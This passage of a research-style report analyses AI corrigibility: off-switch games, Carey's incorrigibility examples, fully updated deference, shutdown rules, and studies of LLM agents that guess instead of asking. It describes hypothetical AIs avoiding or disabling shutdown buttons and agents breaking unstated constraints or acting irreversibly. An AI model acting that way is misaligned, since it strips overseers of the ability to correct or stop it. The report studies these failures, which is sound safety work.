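For the robot that knows the odds, deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 1, as long as ε is below about 0.42. That robot therefore has good reason to defer even to a fairly unreliable person. The unaware robot values deferring at 4 × (1 − ε), so it prefers to act if it thinks she makes any mistakes.

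The two kinds of mistake don't matter equally. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let a person's reliability depend on whether the action is good or bad. Suppose the manager wrongly stops a fraction m of the harmless trips and wrongly allows a fraction n of the harmful ones. Deferring is better than acting if

3.6m + 2.6n < 2.6.

The robot does at least as well by deferring to a human who stops every harmful trip as by acting on its own, provided she stops no more than 72% of the harmless ones. Deferring and acting are equally good if she allows every trip.

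Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't defer to the child. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when the car should stop.

Neth shows that when an agent is confident, even slight unreliability in a human's answers can remove its reason to defer. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time, because of a bad connection or self-deception, Rob does better to book without asking.

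Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice if he could overrule her, because information he can ignore does him no harm. A veto would harm him, because with a 2% error rate he would make the booking even after she said no. Only about 16% of her refusals would be mistakes, but a booking she wants is worth 45 on average, while one she doesn't want is worth −5. Neth concludes that valuing information is not enough to make an agent accept being switched off.

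Neth accepts that Rob is right to go ahead if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable, since Rob estimates that Alice will benefit. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers hoped to avoid specifying a person's preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences may be just as hard. Benavoli and colleagues reply that an agent can include human error in its model from the start, and that approximate probabilities are still much better than none. In 1,000 simulations, their robot learned a person's utility from 30 noisy choices. It never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate, but it sometimes did when it kept approximate probabilities. This supports using probabilities, but it doesn't restore the guarantee that Neth criticises.

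Making the robot doubt everything doesn't solve the problem either. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, more uncertainty gave the robot a stronger reason to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Excess doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Reward models that leave out the truth

Uncertainty about its objective gives an agent no reason to defer if every possibility it considers favours the same action. Suppose the hospital robot is unaware of the experiments and unsure only how much the designer values speed, so that the short route may be worth 2, 4 or 6 points more than the long one. All three values are positive, so the robot expects no benefit from letting the designer stop it. If she does tell it to stop, it will conclude that she made a mistake, whichever value is correct. It might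 learn from further trips which of the three values is correct, but it can't come to assign any probability to −26.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of games to show the effects such an error can have. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's reward function while trying to maximise it. In Carey's games, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

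The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so it ignores the person's advice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. Even if she gained 2 in every other case, her average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects no benefit from obeying it.

Carey then tries several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
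|---|---|
| The robot has to shut down when told to | A sound robot earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9 |
| The same rule, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | The faulty robot avoids it, and the average is negative again |
| A large reward for shutting down | Even a sound robot shuts down, so nobody gains anything |
| A reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would otherwise expect | It works if avoiding the button has a small cost, and fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit |

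The small benefit in the last row could come from reusing the button's parts for something else.

Another of Carey's examples comes closer to unawareness. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, check how well its model predicts a person's instructions, and keep deferring if the predictions are poor. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time.

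The hospital robot could fail in this way if its only action were "use the corridor". During the trial, the laboratory's manager sends it through only when no experiment is running, and the robot correctly predicts when she will send it. After the trial, it uses the corridor at any time. Its test results were perfect because its model did not distinguish between using the corridor during an experiment and using it when none was running.

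### When the agent has finished learning

An agent with the right hypotheses can also lose its reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is the right one. When its programmers move towards the shutdown button, the AI infers that it has been pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose two goals remain, equally likely, and a compromise between them would score 5 under either. If the AI shuts down, the programmers will pursue the right goal themselves and score 7, so shutting down looks better than pursuing the compromise. But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knew which goal was right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than the programmers could, scoring 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information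 about her utility, and they note that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

Once the AI has learned all it can, it has no use for people's decisions. An AI that expects to reach this point has a reason to resist being switched off earlier. One idea discussed on Arbital is to prevent this by giving the AI a goal it can't learn about from observation. That would also remove the AI's reason to defer, since it defers only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right goal.

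Some defenders of the uncertainty approach think this objection does little to undermine it. They argue that an AI no longer needs supervision if its learning ends at the right goal, and that if it ends at the wrong one, the fault lies in how the AI learns, which the designer has to fix anyway. This is a fair account of where the error lies, but people want an off switch partly in case they have made such an error, and an AI that has confidently learned the wrong goal no longer defers when it needs correcting.

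Missing hypotheses make that outcome more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might let people choose between blue and red, but no answer about colours would lead it to reconsider the paperclips.

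### When each side knows something different

So far, the person has known everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The person and the AI share a goal, and she makes the best use of what she knows, but each observes only part of the situation.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a program that is written for one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

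| Computer | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person learns nothing about the program. With version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. With version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she allows it. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs the older program without asking and waits only when it has the newer one. She still lets the newer program run on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The AI now acts without asking her half the time, although they want the same thing and she makes no mistakes.

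Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is an optimal policy for the AI if the person knows everything the AI knows. If the AI knows everything she knows, never deferring is optimal. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make it optimal for the AI to defer less often. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the AI always defers if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, they do best when the AI defers on only one of its two programs, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

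Communication has a similar effect. If the AI can tell the person everything it observes, she can make every decision without reducing their shared payoff. But if it can send only a few different messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care about this even though the AI's policy maximises the shared payoff. Designers may want to know when an AI will avoid shutdown, regardless of whether it should, and the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the person cares about.

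In this game, each side has a concept of what the other observes. But if neither the robot nor its supervisor has ever heard of the experiments, deferring changes nothing. Suppose the robot asks a porter before every trip, as it might when handing over to a mentor. The porter thinks the short route is better and approves it, and three trips in ten ruin an experiment. Each trip is still worth 5 less on average than the long route. In the earlier formula, the porter is a supervisor who allows every harmful trip.

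His approval can even mislead the robot if the robot does know about the experiments. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1 to the possibility that the porter, if he knew about them, would object to a trip because of the damage. If the robot assumes that he has considered everything, his approval lowers this probability to zero. But the porter doesn't know about the experiments, so he would have approved the trip whether or not he would object to the damage, and the probability should stay at 0.1. His approval would be evidence only if the robot told him about the experiments first.

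### Rules that don't depend on doubt

A fixed rule can make a robot stop when told to, even if the robot is sure of its plan. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers could check thoroughly, even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The module must be able to override the robot's other decisions. The robot should have no incentive to remove it, and preferably a small incentive to keep it.

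Benavoli and colleagues build a similar priority into the agent's preferences. A long enough series of tasks could outweigh any finite bonus for obeying an order to stop. With a bonus of 100 points, the robot would obey if ignoring the order gained it only 4 points, but not if it could make 26 more trips worth 4 points each. An infinite bonus would fix this, but then every plan that obeyed the order would be worth infinity, and the robot couldn't choose between them.

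The proposed solution is a lexicographic preference. The robot first compares plans by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers its deliveries only to break ties, so no number of deliveries can compensate for disobeying. An instruction to keep running has the same priority, so the robot doesn't gain by shutting itself down either.

Such absolute priorities are difficult to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive a car, because every trip carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But if the robot's microphone might miss one shutdown order in a million, the robot would still give up any number of deliveries to reduce that chance slightly.

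The rule also covers only what the robot does after it receives an instruction. Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their model and acknowledge that an agent might accept a loss now to influence the button later. Carey's robot that avoids the button does this. Under a fixed rule, a person who knows something the robot doesn't can stop it even when it sees no reason to stop, but the rule doesn't help if the person sees no reason to give the order.

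### Deferral and incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences can support deferral in two ways, depending on whose preferences are incomplete. In the paper by Benavoli and colleagues, the person's preferences are incomplete. Suppose the designer can't decide whether faster deliveries are worth an occasional ruined experiment. If the robot's interface forces her to choose a route each day, she might pick the short one on six days and the long one on four. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will conclude that the short route is better and that she makes mistakes 40% of the time. If it is sure that the short route is worth 4, it values deferring to her at only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

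Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing a perfectly rational person to choose makes her look unreliable, and that a robot with no uncertainty then always avoids her supervision. If she can answer that neither option is better, the robot has no reason to treat her choices as mistakes. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning no other option is better by the standards she cares about. This permits the robot to defer but doesn't always require it to, because acting at once may also be undominated if the two options are incomparable for her.

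In the second approach, the agent itself has the incomplete preferences. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* discusses Sami Petersen's work on such preferences, which complements Elliott Thornley's approach to shutdown. If the hospital robot has no preference between working until noon and working all day, it has no reason to give up anything to keep its button from being pressed.

This differs from the exact indifference in Carey's last repair, which failed because a small benefit from avoiding the button was enough to change the robot's choice. As with the undecided designer, a small bonus doesn't make the robot prefer one of two options it can't rank. But the robot still has to act, and it may avoid the button even without preferring to. It needs another rule for choosing between unranked options, such as Bewley's rule of staying with its current course, and the designer has to make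 sure that leaving the button alone counts as the current course.

### Commitments by agents that expect to learn

An agent could also commit itself to deferring while it still expects to discover things it hasn't thought of. An agent is called updateless if it chooses a plan using its original beliefs and keeps to it even when later evidence favours abandoning it. In 2023 Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed a version for agents with limited awareness, called open-minded updatelessness. When such an agent conceives of a new possibility, it works out what its original beliefs would have been if it had known of that possibility from the start. It then checks whether its plan is still best under those beliefs.

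The idea comes from work on agents that make commitments to one another, but it is also relevant to deferring to people. Suppose the robot expects one corridor in fifty to hide a danger it can't name, and three in ten trips through such a corridor do 26 points of harm. If the people nearby always recognise the danger, waiting for them prevents an average of 0.3 × 26 = 7.8 points of harm per trip there, or about 0.16 per trip across all corridors. Committing to wait everywhere is therefore worthwhile if each wait loses the robot less than about 0.16 points.

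After hundreds of apparently successful trips through one corridor, an ordinary agent might become certain that the corridor was safe and stop waiting. The updateless robot keeps waiting because it still judges the plan by its original beliefs. This offers an answer to the problem of fully updated deference, since the robot's reason to defer is its earlier doubt, which later learning doesn't remove.

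But growing awareness can also undo the commitment. The robot might realise that staff sometimes stop it because they dislike the noise. If its revised beliefs imply that they do this on more than about 4% of trips, and each such stop loses 4 points, waiting is no longer worthwhile even if the wait itself loses nothing, and the robot drops its commitment. That would be reasonable if its estimate were correct, but if it had misread the staff's reasons, it would stop listening to the people who could correct it. The designer could prevent this by making the commitment permanent, but the robot would then keep waiting even in places where the staff really were stopping it because of the noise.

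## Whether the models fit trained systems

So far, the hospital robot's model has been a short list of variables, so anyone could check whether the list included experiments. Neural networks have no such list. Suppose a language-model agent now plans the deliveries. It reads instructions and records as text and acts through software tools. It was trained on a vast amount of writing, including plenty about laboratories, but nobody has specified which possibilities it distinguishes.

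One candidate for the agent's state space is the set of all texts it could produce. A language model gives every possible next word some probability, however small, so it gives some to the sentence "the trip ruined an experiment". By this standard the agent is aware of everything that words can describe, much like the Golden Handcuffs agent with its very broad prior. But the probability of a sentence isn't the probability of the event it describes, and the sentence's probability may have no effect on which corridor the agent uses.

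Another candidate is the set of distinctions that the network makes internally. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in them that correlate with a particular fact. Such a pattern can be strong or weak, and can appear in one context but not another. The formal models need a sharper distinction, because a space in the lattice either can describe experiments or can't.

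### Three meanings of "aware"

Being aware of experiments could mean three different things for a network. The last column of the table is this report's own rough match, because network researchers don't use the economists' models.

| Meaning | How to check | Closest idea in the formal models |
|---|---|---|
| Represented: the network's internal numbers differ when an experiment is running | Try to predict the fact from those numbers | Implicit knowledge |
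| Used: the fact affects what the agent does | Change the fact or its consequences and see whether choices change | Schipper's test with null events |
| Named: the agent mentions the fact when somebody asks | Ask | Explicit knowledge, except that the question may create the awareness |

A network can represent a fact without using it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied problems in mathematics and programming that have no valid answer, such as cot(−540°). They recorded the internal numbers of 11 language models just before each one began to answer, and looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that separated solvable problems from impossible ones. In pairs with one problem of each kind, this sum identified the impossible one about 94% of the time on average. Yet the models often gave an ordinary answer, such as 0, to the impossible problems.

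Du and Hu then strengthened or weakened the signal while the models were answering. In the clearest cases, this was 33 to 52 percentage points more likely than a random push to change whether a model treated the problem as invalid. So the signal can affect behaviour, although it often has too little effect without intervention. The result covers problems that break a formal rule and may not hold for a hazard in a corridor.

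A model can also identify a problem when asked about it but fail to act on it otherwise. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on the film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60–80% of the time. When simply given the questions to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The real gap is probably smaller, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models tested were also older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

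The delivery agent could behave in the same way. It might list "disturbing sensitive equipment" when asked what could go wrong in the corridor, then drive through it on the next trip. Conversely, an agent that learned from porters' routes might avoid the corridor whenever a lamp is lit above the laboratory door, but mention only traffic when asked why.

An agent that names a hazard only when asked is more like a person who is not attending to the hazard than one who lacks the concept of it. Fritz and Lederman distinguish the two cases, while Dekel and colleagues count both as unforeseen contingencies. Du and Hu's results suggest that inattention in a network may differ from inattention in people, because the network has already computed the relevant fact but the fact does not affect its answer.

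The agent might also be indifferent, like the robot that predicts the damage but has no penalty for it. Designers would need to fix each case differently. A general reminder to check who else uses the corridor could help an inattentive agent, while an indifferent agent needs a penalty, and an agent that lacks the concept needs new information or more training.

### How often agents guess and how often they ask

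Language models can meet some requirements that their prompts leave out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements that developers of three applications might have, such as that a travel adviser should remind people about visas. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its application. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did better with requirements about format (70.7%) and worse with conditional ones (22.9%), which apply only in some situations. A rule against using the corridor during experiments is conditional, so it is the kind of requirement that these models met least often when it was unstated.

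A guess that works with one version of a model may also fail with the next. When Yang and colleagues switched to a newer version of the same model, performance on unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% as performance on stated ones. A developer who had never thought of a requirement would have no reason to check whether the new version still met it.

Agents' behavior depends heavily on what is missing from their instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 computer tasks. They ran every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate the effect of answers, the researchers replaced each run in which an agent asked something with the same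 system's results on the complete instruction.

| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Obeyed every constraint | Did both | Did both, if somebody had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal often gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. An agent that is missing a constraint can carry on, so it finishes as often as before and rarely asks anything. The hospital robot is in this position when its reward omits the laboratory. The 4.7% needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents access to tools that broke the constraints. Also, an agent that breaks a rule nobody told it about may still have the concepts to understand the rule.

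Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found a similar pattern in agents that maintain software systems. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old files, and varied how clearly each instruction stated the action and identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and harness, which worked without human approval. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but many still guessed. Among the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% did the right thing and nothing more when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest.

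The severity of the possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems and be irreversible. The rate changed by no more than 5 points for any combination of model and harness. In the economists' terms, a serious mistake was close to a null event for these agents. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent a specific question to ask, whereas a warning about damage doesn't identify a missing fact.

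Agents that do research online also tend to proceed without asking when a question lacks important details. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave three of these agents complete questions and versions with important details removed. On the vaguest versions, the agents asked for clarification in 0.2% to 18.1% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Wen and colleagues call a run "unaware" if neither the agent's visible reasoning nor its answer mentions the gap, and 48% to 93% of runs were unaware in this sense.

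One question was about using a drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, an agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the vaguest questions, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so a reader who checked only the citations would have missed the problem.

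*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that human partners in a joint task rarely asked about ambiguous references and usually acted on a guess. So a low rate of asking doesn't by itself show that an agent lacks something people have. A low rate matters more when a wrong guess has serious consequences or is hard to undo.

### Whether asking helps

Agents can recover much of the performance they lose to incomplete instructions by asking questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks and let agents question a simulated user who knew the answers. For one set of 100 altered tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete every original task in at least one of three attempts. It completed 47% of the altered tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. Agents asked questions in 0% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model and the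 set of tasks.

Agents also asked less when questions would burden the user more, as they should under the value-of-information calculation. In 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. Asking improved partial progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

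Agents do much worse when they have to find several gaps for themselves. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), each of 300 tasks had three to five hidden gaps, and an agent had to ask about all of them to succeed. On database tasks, four models succeeded 86–91% of the time with complete information but only 5–39% of the time when they had to decide what to ask. On programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

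Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written task. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of 263 paired tasks about when an agent should not act, in 37% of cases the reason to stop likewise emerges only as the agent uses its tools. A single round of questions before the first delivery would therefore miss many gaps.

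An agent that recognises a gap can also state an assumption and continue. This makes the guess visible, but the guess may still be wrong. In three of four comparisons by Wen and colleagues, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers in which the agent didn't recognise the gap, probably because agents noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) argue in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that telling a model to ask clarifying questions isn't enough. The models they prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They instead train a model with two rewards, one for asking when a query is ambiguous and one for questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. Another trained agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to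 ask in about 84% of all cases, vague and clear. Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model through training, and the improvement carried over between databases and programming.

All these experiments have an important limitation as evidence about unawareness. The researchers started with a complete instruction and removed something, and in the studies where a simulated person answered questions, they gave that person the missing piece. This setup represents a designer who knew the missing information but forgot to write it down or didn't bother. It doesn't represent a designer who has never heard of the laboratory and so couldn't answer even a perfect question about it.

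### Estimates of success

An agent that can't name what is missing might still recognize that it is likely to fail. Its estimated chance of failure could then serve as ξ, the chance of an unspecified surprise, because it covers causes the agent can't identify. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested such estimates. Every model tested was overconfident about programming tasks, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

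In one experiment, models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for success and cost them $1 for failure. A contract is worth accepting if the chance of success is above one half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of that chance, but the estimates were too high. For example, a model that puts its chance at 0.7 when it is really 0.4 will accept and lose 20 cents on average. Some models became more selective after seeing their failures. But on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

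This is encouraging for the economists' approach, because it suggests that better estimates would lead to better decisions. But the models in this experiment learned whether they had failed, and an agent scored only on its deliveries would not learn that.

### An aware agent with an unaware designer

Broad training on text makes it less common for the agent and its designer to both be unaware of something. The delivery agent's training data probably included text about vibration, delicate samples and signs on laboratory doors. If its designer has never thought of these things, the agent is better informed than the designer, and they are missing from its objective rather than from its model of the world.

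The later stages of training don't necessarily close that gap. The agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment did as well at finishing tasks without the constraint as with it, so a company that rewards agents for finishing tasks gives them no reason to use what they can represent. An ensemble of reward models would help only if some of them had learned about the constraint.

Scoring can even discourage models from asking questions. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators who judge a single answer in isolation may mark a request for missing information as unhelpful. The researchers wrote 91 prompts in which values conflicted, people reasonably disagreed or important information was missing. Of 364 responses from four models, 13.7% recognised the difficulty and handled it properly. This was a small pilot with invented cases, so it illustrates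 the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

However, rewards may not be the original cause. Du and Hu compared six models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Even before that training, the signal for an impossible problem was nearly unrelated to the one that triggers refusals of harmful requests. This suggests that later training mostly failed to connect the two signals, rather than teaching the models to hide what they had recognised. An agent could also stay silent because disclosure would lower its reward, but none of these experiments can distinguish that from simply failing to mention something.

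### Guides that rely on judgment

No company can list every situation its model might face. OpenAI's Model Spec, as updated in October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both rely on the model's judgment where the text gives no answer. In economic terms, each resembles an incomplete contract, whose author leaves gaps for another party to fill.

With human contracts, that party is often a court. If a mover breaks a vase, a judge who had no part in the move decides what the contract required. An AI agent both interprets the guide and does the work, and the company may see only that the delivery arrived. The company can revise the guide or retrain the model afterwards, but someone first has to notice that the agent filled a gap badly.

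Relying on the agent's judgment has a clear advantage when the designer is unaware of a relevant possibility. A general rule against damaging other people's work covers experiments even if the designer has never heard of the laboratory. But the agent has to recognise that a tray of samples is somebody's work and that driving past might damage it, so the result depends less on what the designer imagined and more on what the agent notices and uses. The experiments with missing constraints and conditional requirements did not test either company's guide, but they suggest that agents are still unreliable at this.

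A longer guide could leave fewer gaps, but a model might follow each rule in it less well, a drawback that isn't among economists' usual reasons for incomplete contracts. Yang and colleagues found that as a prompt stated more requirements, models followed each of them less well, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. Adding a rule about laboratories, for example, might make a model follow the surrounding rules less well. The effect was larger for a smaller model. The study tested instructions in a prompt, so training a model on a guide may work differently.

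An agent also can't use judgment to discover a preference that the designer doesn't have. Suppose she finds any penalty from 10 to 50 points for a spoiled experiment equally defensible. An agent that settles on 20 takes the corridor and one that settles on 50 takes the long route, and either agent has made the decision for her. Bao and colleagues point out that developers often drop examples on which annotators disagree, so a model may get the least training in these cases. The agent would do better to report that the choice depends on a question the designer hasn't decided.

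### Does machine learning ignore the unknown?

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) make the strongest general criticism in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They argue that machine learning largely neglects robustness to a qualitatively unknown future. They call this kind of unknown Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can measure.

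Lehman and colleagues mainly criticise reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise reward. Its standard theory assumes that people will use the agent in the same world it trained in. Designers train the agent on the problems they anticipate and hope that it will generalise. Lehman and colleagues warn that optimising hard against these problems can make an agent more fragile, because it learns to rely on the assumption that nothing else will happen.

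Lehman and colleagues contrast this with evolution, which keeps producing varied organisms, and those that can't cope die out. Zebra mussels from Europe reached the American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived there, although nothing had prepared them for the new environment. The researchers think machine learning could borrow more from evolution.

The criticism of the standard theory is fair. Even the cautious agents discussed earlier depend on a set of hypotheses that contains the danger, or on a prior too broad for any computer to use. "Largely" is also accurate, since a few researchers have built learners that discover new actions or variables. But the criticism groups together cases that need different remedies. In one of its examples, a self-driving car is confused by traffic lights on the back of a trailer. That car may well represent both traffic lights and trailers but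 fail to combine them correctly, while another car might lack one of the concepts altogether.

Lehman and colleagues also quote John Kay and Mervyn King on why it is hard to assign probabilities to new ideas: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." This is true of the wheel specifically, but someone could still have assigned a probability to an unspecified improvement in transport, as Karni and Vierø's catch-all outcome allows. That probability would not have helped them decide what to build.

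Evolution is a less helpful model for objectives than for survival. The mussels are a favourable example, because people notice the species that spread and seldom count the arrivals that died. More importantly, selection removes only the flaws that affect whatever is being selected for. If a hospital tried a hundred varied robots and kept the ones that made the most deliveries, those robots would be good at coping with blocked corridors and broken lifts but could still ruin experiments. A hospital also can't safely rely on robots failing to learn about every hazard.

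The experiments of 2025 and 2026 neither confirm nor refute the broader claim. They show that agents handle unstated requirements unevenly, but someone had thought of each requirement in advance. Researchers have done little to test whether large models cope with something that their designers did not anticipate and their training data did not cover.

### A nullness test for the delivery agent

Nobody seems to have applied the economists' nullness criterion to a language-model agent, but the corridor example suggests a way to do it. The agent gets a floor plan, a log, a score sheet and an instruction to deliver a tray and earn the highest score it can. The log shows that the laboratory had to repeat an experiment after one corridor trip in ten. The long route always scores 6. The sheet gives a corridor trip one score if the laboratory then repeats an experiment and another if it doesn't.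 Only these two scores change between versions of the test.

| Version | Score if the laboratory repeats an experiment | Score if it doesn't | Average score in the corridor | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | Corridor |
| B | −50 | 10 | 4 | Long route |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5.5 | Long route |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | Long route |

Versions A and B differ only in what happens if the trip spoils an experiment, and versions A and C only in what happens if it doesn't. An agent that switches to the long route in both B and C is taking account of whether the trip spoils an experiment, so neither that event nor its opposite is null. If it switches in C but not in B, it acts as if a spoiled experiment were impossible, despite the log. If it switches in neither, both appear to be null, which is Schipper's sign of unawareness. In version D, included as a check, every corridor trip scores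 5, so no probability could justify taking the corridor. An agent that takes it anyway is ignoring both lines of the sheet.

The tester should run each version about 200 times, always with a fresh copy of the agent, and vary the wording and the order of the files. With that many runs, the tester would detect a fall in the agent's use of the corridor from 90% to 80% of trips about four times in five. Another version could replace the two lines about the laboratory with "xxxx". *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) did this with whole task descriptions, to see whether agents would keep acting without one. If the agent behaves the same in B as with the meaningless text, it probably isn't using the sheet.

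One more version tests for a missing penalty. The sheet gives 10 points for every corridor trip and doesn't mention the laboratory, while the log stays the same. If an agent avoided the corridor in B but uses it here without comment, it can take experiments into account but does so only when they affect its score. After each run, the tester can ask a copy of the agent what might have gone wrong. If she has access to the network's internal numbers, she can also check whether they differ between trips that spoil experiments and trips that don't. Together, these tests would cover all three meanings of "aware" in one setting.

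The test would not show whether the agent would have thought of experiments unprompted, because the log or the sheet mentions them in every version. It also couldn't prove that an event is null, because the definition covers every possible change in consequences and the test tries only a few, so it could miss a small effect. An agent that never switches might be inattentive or bad at arithmetic. Switching correctly every time would show that the agent responds to a written score, but its training may have taught it to pursue something different when there is no sheet. Success with laboratories wouldn't guarantee success with operating theatres. A designer who had never heard of the laboratory couldn't run the test, because she wouldn't know which two lines to put on the sheet.
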